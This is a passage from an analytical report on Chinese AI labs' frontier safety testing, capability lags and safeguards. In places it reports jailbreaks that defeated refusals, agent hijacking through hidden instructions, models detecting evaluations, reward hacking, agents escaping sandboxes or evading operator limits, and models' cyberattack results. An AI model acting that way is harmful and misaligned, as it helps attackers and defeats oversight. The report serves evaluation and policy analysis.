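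The industry group restated the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. The new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) describe DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from this second round. They also write that compliance with the earlier Seoul commitments is patchy around the world and that none of the Chinese companies that signed had fulfilled them.

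A reader commented beneath the article that it is highly misleading. The commenter says the "second round" was only a work plan for the industry alliance, so no company had signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed in the same month how they were carrying out the original commitments. The comment links to a CAICT web page. If this is correct, DeepSeek's absence means very little. The disclosures still wouldn't settle whether the companies kept their commitments, because SemiAnalysis declined to count companies' descriptions of their own safety procedures as test results.

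Many signatories were meanwhile working on a different kind of safety, content safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports that ten of the 17 companies contributed to Chinese standards that took effect that November. A set of sample test questions, marketed as a supplement to one of the standards, checks whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power and public artwork as a possible form of extremism. Helping to write such standards takes skilled staff, so at least some of these companies had people available to work on safety rules when the state organised the effort.

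### Has any signatory published a framework?

By December 2025, none of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had a public safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that Z.ai had said it was developing a plan for existential risk. The institute's next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), lists five companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks, all of them American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A Chinese company could have published a brief framework that the institute did not highlight, but there is no sign of one from Z.ai, more than two years after it signed the Seoul commitments.

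It is difficult to blame the missing frameworks on weak models, because a company can write a framework long before its own models become dangerous. It is also difficult to blame a shortage of chips, because writing a plan takes skilled staff but almost no computing power. Chinese companies also have a domestic example to copy. Elmgren and colleagues report that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a detailed Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, along with an analysis of the risks of several Chinese and foreign models.

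Nathan Labenz's guess that Chinese companies leave standard-setting to the government fits this evidence better. Or companies may see no benefit in a document that critics could later hold against them.

The American frameworks may also be weaker than they seem. The Future of Life Institute says they have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who has the authority to decide. Australia's Department of Industry likewise says in *Second key update* that outsiders find such commitments difficult to verify. Even so, a framework records what a company intends to do, so critics can quote it when the company does otherwise.

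### Does DeepSeek test more than it publishes?

The audit doesn't rule out the possibility that Chinese labs test their models without publishing the results. Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, stresses that SemiAnalysis measured public disclosure, not whether companies had tested their models internally. SemiAnalysis said so too, and its researchers could report only that they hadn't found a result in the documents they examined.

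DeepSeek is the company with the most evidence on both sides. In a public document about its models and training, it says it runs safety evaluations and attack tests and is developing internal systems to manage risk. Arab48 points out that describing a policy is different from publishing a result that readers can connect to a particular model. Even if DeepSeek's statement is entirely accurate, it therefore doesn't add to the SemiAnalysis count.

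A September 2025 news report included a claim that DeepSeek evaluates frontier risks internally without publishing the results. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions this claim and notes that it is anonymous. The post also says DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before it released the weights of its V3.2 model. Both statements could be true, since DeepSeek could have tested the model without publishing anything. But outsiders can't check the claim of private testing, because they don't know who made it and have no results to examine. The claim is therefore only weak evidence that DeepSeek does much frontier testing, though it is a reason not to say that DeepSeek does none.

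DeepSeek's own technical papers are better evidence because they include a result that makes the company look bad. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, the papers report that jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that only wanted to appear careful would be unlikely to publish that figure, which suggests that DeepSeek does test its safeguards seriously, at least some of the time.

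DeepSeek says that its "risk control system" deals with the problem. Lingua Sinica's writers doubt this, because the chatbot on DeepSeek's website still gave them dangerous instructions, even though the system was presumably running there. Even if the system worked perfectly, it would not protect the open-weight model when someone else runs it. In this case, more disclosure made the gap in safeguards look larger. The disclosure explanation assumes that unpublished results would reflect well on the labs, but they might be embarrassing.

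Timing also makes the SemiAnalysis figures harder to interpret. The audit counts DeepSeek's R1 as a late disclosure, like most of the 31 models with results, because its 12 pages on safety came out after the launch. A late disclosure may mean that the company tested the model before launch but left the results out of its first report, which kept useful information from users. It may also mean that the company ran the test months after launch, which is a more serious failure because it released the model without knowing the results.

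### Safety evidence that the audit leaves out

Chinese technical papers also contain safety information that doesn't count as a test result. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* examines several labs' disclosures about misbehaving AI agents. The labs' papers describe agents exploiting network access that their sandboxes already allowed, and in some cases crashing the company's own infrastructure. When Colville's article was published, none described an agent that had broken out of a properly secured sandbox or caused an incident at another organisation. MiniMax has since gone further, describing a sandbox escape in its December disclosure about M4.

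Much of this misbehaviour is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. In June, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on rewarding coding agents, which concluded that sustained training towards an imperfect goal makes reward hacking inevitable. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for limiting reward hacking. Research like this can help other developers build safer agents, but an audit of releases counts a paper only if it gives a specific safety result for a released model.

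The same is true of some precautions. Inferential Gap, another newsletter, reports that Z.ai announced a staged release of GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 because the model's skills could serve both attackers and defenders. Z.ai also offered to help open-source maintainers check their projects for vulnerabilities. A company that takes such steps has presumably learned something about what its model can do, but users can't learn from the announcement alone how capable the model is.

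State rules can also limit what a lab publishes. Colville reports that Z.ai published a list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, all of which the company said were already public. Z.ai later removed the list and said that future findings would appear through state vulnerability databases. China's cybersecurity rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. The authorities may therefore know more about Chinese models than foreign researchers do. This supports the disclosure explanation for cyber risks, where these rules apply, but it doesn't explain why labs publish so little about biological risks.

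CAICT tests Chinese models itself and has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that companies take part through the industry alliance. CAICT mostly leaves model names out of its results, so readers usually can't match a score to a release. An audit could therefore list a company as having published nothing even if it took part in every round.

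Independent groups can fill some of the gap. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, published the results of 34 tests of an updated DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. It used the public API, without funding or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Users can learn something about the model from these results, but not whether DeepSeek had already run similar tests or whether the results would have changed its decision to release the model.

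## What tests of the models show about danger and safeguards

Anyone who downloads a Chinese model can test what it can do and how hard it is to make it do something harmful, which its developer's own documents mostly leave out. Weakness can explain poor safeguards only if the models are too weak to help an attacker, because poor safeguards then do little damage. Testers have studied hacking much more thoroughly than biology or loss of control, so it is clearer whether the models are strong enough to help with hacking.

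### How far behind the models are

Most testers express the gap as a lag, the time between a Chinese model's release and the release of the first American model that performed about as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. In May 2026 it calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but most leading open-weight models are Chinese.

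The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind leading US models, twice the gap given above. DeepSeek's own technical report had suggested that the model matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro did well on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported and worse on some that it didn't, such as PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI built PortBench and keeps the tasks private, so developers can't train on them. It also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked them after seeing which ones made DeepSeek look bad.

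The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models* found the same pattern more widely. Public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private ones. The post also cautions that private tests can make Chinese models look weaker than they are, because testers often run them through outside companies that promise not to keep the data but may host the models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

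A lag in months also does not show how large the difference in ability is. CAISI gives each model a single ability score, using a method from school exams that assigns an ability to each student and a difficulty to each question. The probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when the two are equal. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

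The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most detailed figures on hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst with little security knowledge could solve to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On a longer exercise, a simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

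CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and got nearly the same result. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the American frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

AISI warns that its figures cover only cyber capabilities and should not be extended to other abilities. The figures are also of little use for comparing Chinese models with the strongest hacking models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing, and neither GLM-5.2 nor V4-Pro had matched them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October the best open-weight model for hacking was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with a lag of six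 to seven months.

| Tester and date | What it measured | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five areas, including hacking and mathematics | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
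| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

By all of these figures, the best Chinese models are less than a year behind the leading US models, but the figures don't form a trend because the testers used different tasks and models. A gap of less than a year makes it hard to argue that the labs can put off safety work for years, but it doesn't show whether the models are dangerous now.

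### What the models can do in a cyberattack

AISI's simulated network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside it and has to complete a 32-step attack without help. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert around 20 hours.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on this network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody tells it to and gives it initial access.

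One success in ten attempts can still be dangerous because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro (which got less far), compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Real companies are harder targets than the simulated network, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a working attack path built in by its designers.

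The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In a separate CAISI test two weeks earlier, Mythos Preview scored 57%. K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

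Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found similar limits. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model was strongest on self-contained technical problems. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 was much more reliable at long attacks, keeping track of where it was and recovering from failed approaches. On the hardest set, which involves open-ended research on real targets, K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

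Earlier in the year, such limits applied to American models too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested eight Chinese and five American models, using versions available by the end of January. The researchers ran standard hacking challenges and their own set of simulated attacks, which they had expanded to 32 environments. The models solved easy and medium challenges quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They also tended to succeed at the first try or not at all, because they were bad at learning from errors. Within six months, K3 was recovering from its errors and had completed a 32-step attack.

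GLM-5.3 is even harder to call harmless. The source code of a security fix for the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update, which lets an attacker study the fix to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and would require only one click from the victim.

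Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai staged the release and held the weights back for two weeks because it knew the model could be dangerous. Its claim that the model matched Mythos is less certain. If Epoch counted the lag back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was at the level of early 2026, before Mythos came out. If Epoch counted from October, the two models would be about level.

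The claim that Chinese models cannot do severe harm is therefore weak for cyberattacks. K3 could sometimes get through a poorly defended network, and GLM-5.3 could attack widely used software. Neither result shows that a beginner could cause a disaster with these models, because an attacker would still need to find victims, avoid detection and make use of the access. But a model can still be of real use to a criminal who can do those things.

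### Biology and loss of control

There is much less evidence on biology. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is another estimate of lag and doesn't measure danger, because a model may answer difficult questions about viruses and still be of little help to someone whose experiment keeps failing.

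CAISI's biology test doesn't fill this gap because it measured how often models answered sensitive questions and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. Liu and colleagues' laboratory covered biological and chemical risks in the first version of its report, with tasks such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, but the February 2026 update did not revisit those risks.

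American companies' tests allow a rough guess about GLM-5.2's biological risk. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. CAISI considers GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025. If it is as good at biology as at other things, the same doubt applies to it. But its skills are uneven. It was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, and it could just as easily be further behind in biology. Nobody has shown whether Chinese models are dangerous in biology.

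None of these tests suggests that a Chinese model is close to threatening humanity's survival. In the simulated network, someone had to give K3 a target and access. Chinese researchers who see an existential threat as distant may well be right about their own models, but that is no reason to skip tests for misuse, because a criminal can do severe harm with a model far too weak to escape human control.

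Concordia AI and Z.ai together wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November. It gives guidance for developers of open-weight models in general, and is the closest thing to a frontier safety framework with Z.ai's name on it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue that a company with a closed model can tolerate a somewhat higher level of risky capability, because its filters and access controls reduce the danger. A company that releases weights loses those controls permanently, so they say it should test earlier, with further checks starting at lower levels of capability.

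This weakens the follower argument. If an American company tightens its protections once a model reaches a certain level of hacking skill, then by this reasoning a Chinese company that plans to release weights should tighten its own at a lower level. Its models may reach that lower level at about the same time as the American models reach the higher one, even though the company is six months behind. However, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse.

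### What the models refuse to do

In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI had to leave one benchmark unfinished.

CAISI's results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks that stated no bad intention, although each could run for up to 300 turns. Its refusal training apparently makes it respond more to how a request is worded than to what the finished product could do, so an attacker can get help by leaving out the reason for a request.

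In the joint British and American test, K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

This may be partly deliberate. Security professionals also build attacks, to find out whether a flaw is serious, and GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke in because it did not refuse to help. A company with a closed model can limit help with building attacks to vetted customers, but a company that releases the weights has to make one decision for everybody.

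GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. Jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker gained little by using them. The model also resisted agent hijacking well. In this kind of attack, somebody hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent works for the attacker instead of its user. None of the 31 publicly available attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. When an automated system devised new ones, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

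GLM-5.2 is better at resisting hijacking than at refusing to build an attack on Chrome. Commercial incentives could explain this at least as well as a lack of ability could. Protection against hijacking is safety work that benefits the customer, who doesn't want an assistant that forwards private email to a stranger, while refusing to build the attack protects other people and may annoy the customer. CAISI adds that Z.ai published no results of its own for hacking ability, agent security or safeguards.

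GLM-5.2 hacks as well as Opus 4.6 but had almost no defence against being used to build attacks. If Chinese labs scaled their safeguards to the danger, it should have had some. Weaker models could still explain the lack of safeguards only if Z.ai didn't know how capable GLM-5.2 was, or thought that others had already made the same ability available.

### Rankings of resistance to jailbreaks

FAR.AI, a research group that studies how easily people can break AI systems' defences, has compared developers more broadly. According to The Cognitive Revolution's summary, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to jailbreak, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are easier, and Chinese models are easier still. Google and xAI are also American and well funded, so nationality and money can't explain the whole ranking.

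Concordia AI publishes a chart that plots capability against safety for 47 models. Its scores cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Labenz sees the same order in this chart as in FAR.AI's work, and concludes that Chinese models are visibly below Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line. The agreement on order is useful because the two groups work in different countries. The models' position relative to the line is less meaningful because it depends on how Concordia converts very different tests into two scores, and on a different scale the same models could be above it. The chart also can't separate the effect of capability from that of money, since OpenAI and Anthropic have more of both.

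Chinese labs also differ from one another. Neo Research, a testing group in Singapore, tried a three-year-old jailbreak called "Do Anything Now", which tells a model to ignore its safety training. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that it worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Labs had had years to defend against this prompt. Two of DeepSeek's competitors had done it, so a general lack of know-how in China can't explain DeepSeek's failure.

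China's own testers have found weaknesses too. In July 2025 CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, tested 15 models for safety and security when writing code. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. CAICT didn't say which models got which rating, so the results can't be used to compare the companies. It also didn't include any American models for comparison.

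CAICT and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group also found that 6% of the reasoning DeepSeek's R1 wrote out before answering touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new content security risk. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often, or three times as often, when testers tried to trick it. We can't tell how serious this is without knowing the usual rate. These results show that a government-linked body was telling Chinese companies about weak safeguards by 2025, so they did not have to rely on American critics.

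### Testing the weights, the API or the app

The measured gap in safeguards also depends on whether the models were tested with filters. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without filters. For the safeguard tests, it used the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters on. CAISI says that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own API might give different results, especially for safeguards.

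CAISI's comparison is therefore a good guide to what an attacker could get hold of, but not to how well each company trains its models to refuse. To measure that, CAISI would have to send the same harmful requests to Claude with its filters off. CAISI had versions of three American models without filters but reported only their capability scores, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between GLM-5.2 and Claude is due to filters.

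CAISI removed the filters from GLM-5.2 but left its refusal training in place. An attacker could remove that too, so the unfiltered model doesn't show the worst case. Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless training data weakened a model's safeguards. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records could weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

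Chinese consumer apps may be stricter than the same models run from downloaded weights, because Chinese rules apply mainly to the service and the apps have filters like those that deleted answers while Labenz was reading them. But these filters don't necessarily close the gap in safeguards, since Lingua Sinica's writers got dangerous instructions from DeepSeek's own website and Fangcun AI found weaknesses through DeepSeek's API.

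Some people in China argue that few attackers can run the largest open models. Tse and colleagues partly agree, because they think running and retraining these models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But someone without the hardware can pay an outside hosting company to use an unmodified Chinese model. The developer's filters and account checks don't apply there, though the hosting company may choose to have its own. The need for hardware is therefore a bigger obstacle to removing a model's refusals than to using a model that already helps with exploit development.

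### Models that behave differently under test

All these results depend on models behaving in tests as they would in real use. Neo Research adapted an Anthropic test that puts models in fictional scenarios that threaten their goals or continued operation, and measured how often the models recognised the scenario as a test and adjusted their behaviour. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%.

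A low score is not necessarily a good sign, because it may reflect a model's lack of ability. DeepSeek's model often noted in its written reasoning that the scenario was fictional, but the researchers think it was too weak to act on this consistently. If so, the problem should grow as Chinese models improve, and a lab that waits for stronger models before testing will have less reliable tests. Clement Neo, a co-founder of Neo Research, told the South China Morning Post that Western labs such as Anthropic have invested heavily in research on this problem, while Chinese labs have concentrated on capability.

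A model that recognises a test could appear more honest or obedient than it is, so Claude's good behaviour in such scenarios deserves at least as much suspicion as Kimi's. But recognising a test can't explain a successful attack on a simulated network, because a model could hide a skill it has but can't fake one it lacks.

Other misbehaviour has already appeared in Chinese models. The loophole Kimi K3 exploited in Frontier Security's test let it get around its operators' limits, a small-scale version of what researchers call loss of control. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when as little as 1% to 5% of its training examples were flawed. They also found that reminding AI agents to act safely gave only superficial protection against bad habits the agents had picked up while working. Chinese labs' models are already capable enough to show these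 failures, so a lab doesn't need the world's strongest model to study them.

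## Comparing developers with similar models or similar money

GLM-5.2's weak defences against misuse are only one case. A broader test of the capability explanation is to compare how much frontier safety work each Chinese lab does with how much OpenAI or Anthropic did when their models were equally strong. A second test is to examine rich companies with weaker models.

### When Chinese models should have reached "High" risk

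OpenAI's frontier safety framework requires the company to add safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the "High" level. In biology, a model reaches this level if it could give someone with basic training real help in making a known biological weapon. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it could remove the main obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by finding and exploiting flaws automatically.

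OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. It first treated one as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Both decisions were precautions, made because OpenAI couldn't rule out that the products could do the harm in question, although it hadn't shown that either could.

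The measured lags give rough dates for when Chinese models reached the same levels. For biology, Epoch's average lag of four months gives mid-November 2025, or perhaps October for the Chinese models closest to the frontier. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives mid-March 2026. For cyber, testers measured lags of four to seven months, which gives a date between early June and early September 2026.

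### What Chinese labs published around those dates

Three of the leading Chinese labs published almost nothing on biological risk in that period. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers evidence up to 8 November, close to the earliest likely date. The institute advised DeepSeek and Alibaba to start publishing "system cards and basic model evaluations". A system card is a report on a model's abilities, risks and tests.

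The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers evidence up to 3 June, well after the latest date for biology. The institute looked for tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, scheming (a model secretly working against its developer) and manipulation. It found none for DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai gave one relevant figure for GLM-5, a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real open-source software. But the institute did not count this as risk assessment.

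CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 was as capable as American models from about August 2025, a month after OpenAI's decision on biology. OpenAI would probably have tested a model that capable for biological risks and added safeguards.

A similar comparison is possible without OpenAI's label. According to the Summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantial testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. That edition covered evidence up to 24 June 2025. Even with a lag of eight months, Chinese models would have caught up with those American models by late February 2026. In June 2026, the institute still found no comparable tests from the three Chinese companies it examined.

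Other Chinese companies may have done better. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI found in a July 2026 report that five of the ten major Chinese developers it reviewed had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model. They didn't do this for every release, and the evaluations may not have covered severe risks.

The capability explanation fits the evidence on hacking better. Z.ai published no results on hacking risk for GLM-5.2, which came out near the start of the June to September window. But in August it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because it knew the model could be dangerous. Moonshot published its hacking test of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about a month after the window closed. So both labs began taking visible precautions when their models were about as good at hacking as the first model OpenAI treated as High.

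The capability explanation has to account for why the same thing didn't happen in biology. One possible reason is that labs notice hacking skill during ordinary programming work, which includes finding and fixing bugs. They are much less likely to discover by accident that a model could help someone grow a virus.

### How much the dates can prove

The biology date is the less reliable of the two because nobody has measured the lag in that field well. The testers measured most of these lags in 2026, so the lags in 2025 may have been different.

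OpenAI's "High" rating is also one company's judgment. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own first threshold for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, although the model came out months after ChatGPT agent. Meta's conclusion about Muse Spark was closer to OpenAI's. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Meta's report, the model without safeguards met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemistry and biology because Meta couldn't rule out that it would substantially help an attacker.

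A Chinese lab might therefore have tested a similar model in good faith and decided that it needed no extra safeguards. But Google had to test Gemini to reach that conclusion, and it published an account of the tests. So having weaker models can excuse missing safeguards more easily than it can excuse a lack of published tests.

### What American labs did with weaker models

The history of OpenAI and Anthropic also counts against the claim that weak models don't need testing. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. It found in early tests that the model could not.

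In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial in which 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students attempted tasks related to making a biological threat. Some had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and they did at most slightly better than those with only the internet. Anthropic published its first frontier safety framework in September 2023. It tested the Claude 3 models against that framework before releasing them in March 2024, and concluded that they didn't need the framework's next level of protection.

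All of these models were much weaker than GLM-5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic tested them partly to find out whether they were dangerous, and mostly found that they were not.

The early American tests count against the claim that a lab naturally leaves testing until its models become dangerous. They don't refute the follower argument, because a Chinese lab that reached GPT-4's level in 2024 could learn from OpenAI's experience, while OpenAI had no earlier release at that level to learn from.

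American labs haven't expanded every kind of testing as their models improved. Anthropic ran controlled trials to measure how much Opus 4.6 helped people with biological tasks, but ran none for the later Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine flagship models in its 2026 comparison. These trials are slow and need many participants, so a company that releases a new model every few months may find them hard to fit in.

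### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The AI Safety Index compares companies at the same date, whatever the strength of their models. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, or indicators, from public documents and a survey. It grouped the indicators into six areas:

- risk assessment, meaning tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on them
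- current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for controlling much more powerful AI
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They judged each company against an absolute standard and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score. The scores use the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C is worth 2.0 and an F is worth 0.

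The table shows the scores alongside a rough estimate of where each company's models and resources stood in the first half of 2026. The lags in months come from CAISI. Resources can differ very widely. For example, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian.

| Company | Models | Resources | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
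| Anthropic | Among the strongest | Very large | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Among the strongest | Very large | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | Close to the strongest | Very large | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Behind the leaders | Very large | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | About 6 months behind | Start-up | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba | Behind the leaders | Large | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) |
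| xAI | Behind the leaders | Large | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | About 8 months behind | Start-up | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Further behind | Start-up | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The institute grades OpenAI C in its table but C+ in its text, and the C+ fits the score better. Z.ai ranked fifth, Alibaba sixth and DeepSeek eighth. The three failing grades went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, so the institute called inadequate safety a global problem rather than a regional one.

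The three leaders have kept the same order in all three editions, but scores further down are less stable. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between July and December 2025 and then fell by more than half, though the company's practice probably did not change that much. The institute added indicators in both later editions, including ones for serious incidents and military use in 2026, and some of the experts changed. Differences as small as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba are therefore not meaningful.

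Z.ai and DeepSeek both got an F for risk assessment in summer 2025 and again in summer 2026, although their models had become much stronger. In the winter between, Z.ai got a D+ and DeepSeek a D. If Chinese labs increased their testing as their models improved, these grades should have risen over the year.

### Is the index fair to Chinese companies?

The index rewards disclosure, so a company that tests its models in private can get the same F as one that doesn't test them. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often can't tell poor practice from poor transparency. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the institute's survey in 2026, and three of the four failed. Answering the survey is also one of the indicators, so a company that ignores it can lose marks both for not responding and for the information it didn't provide.

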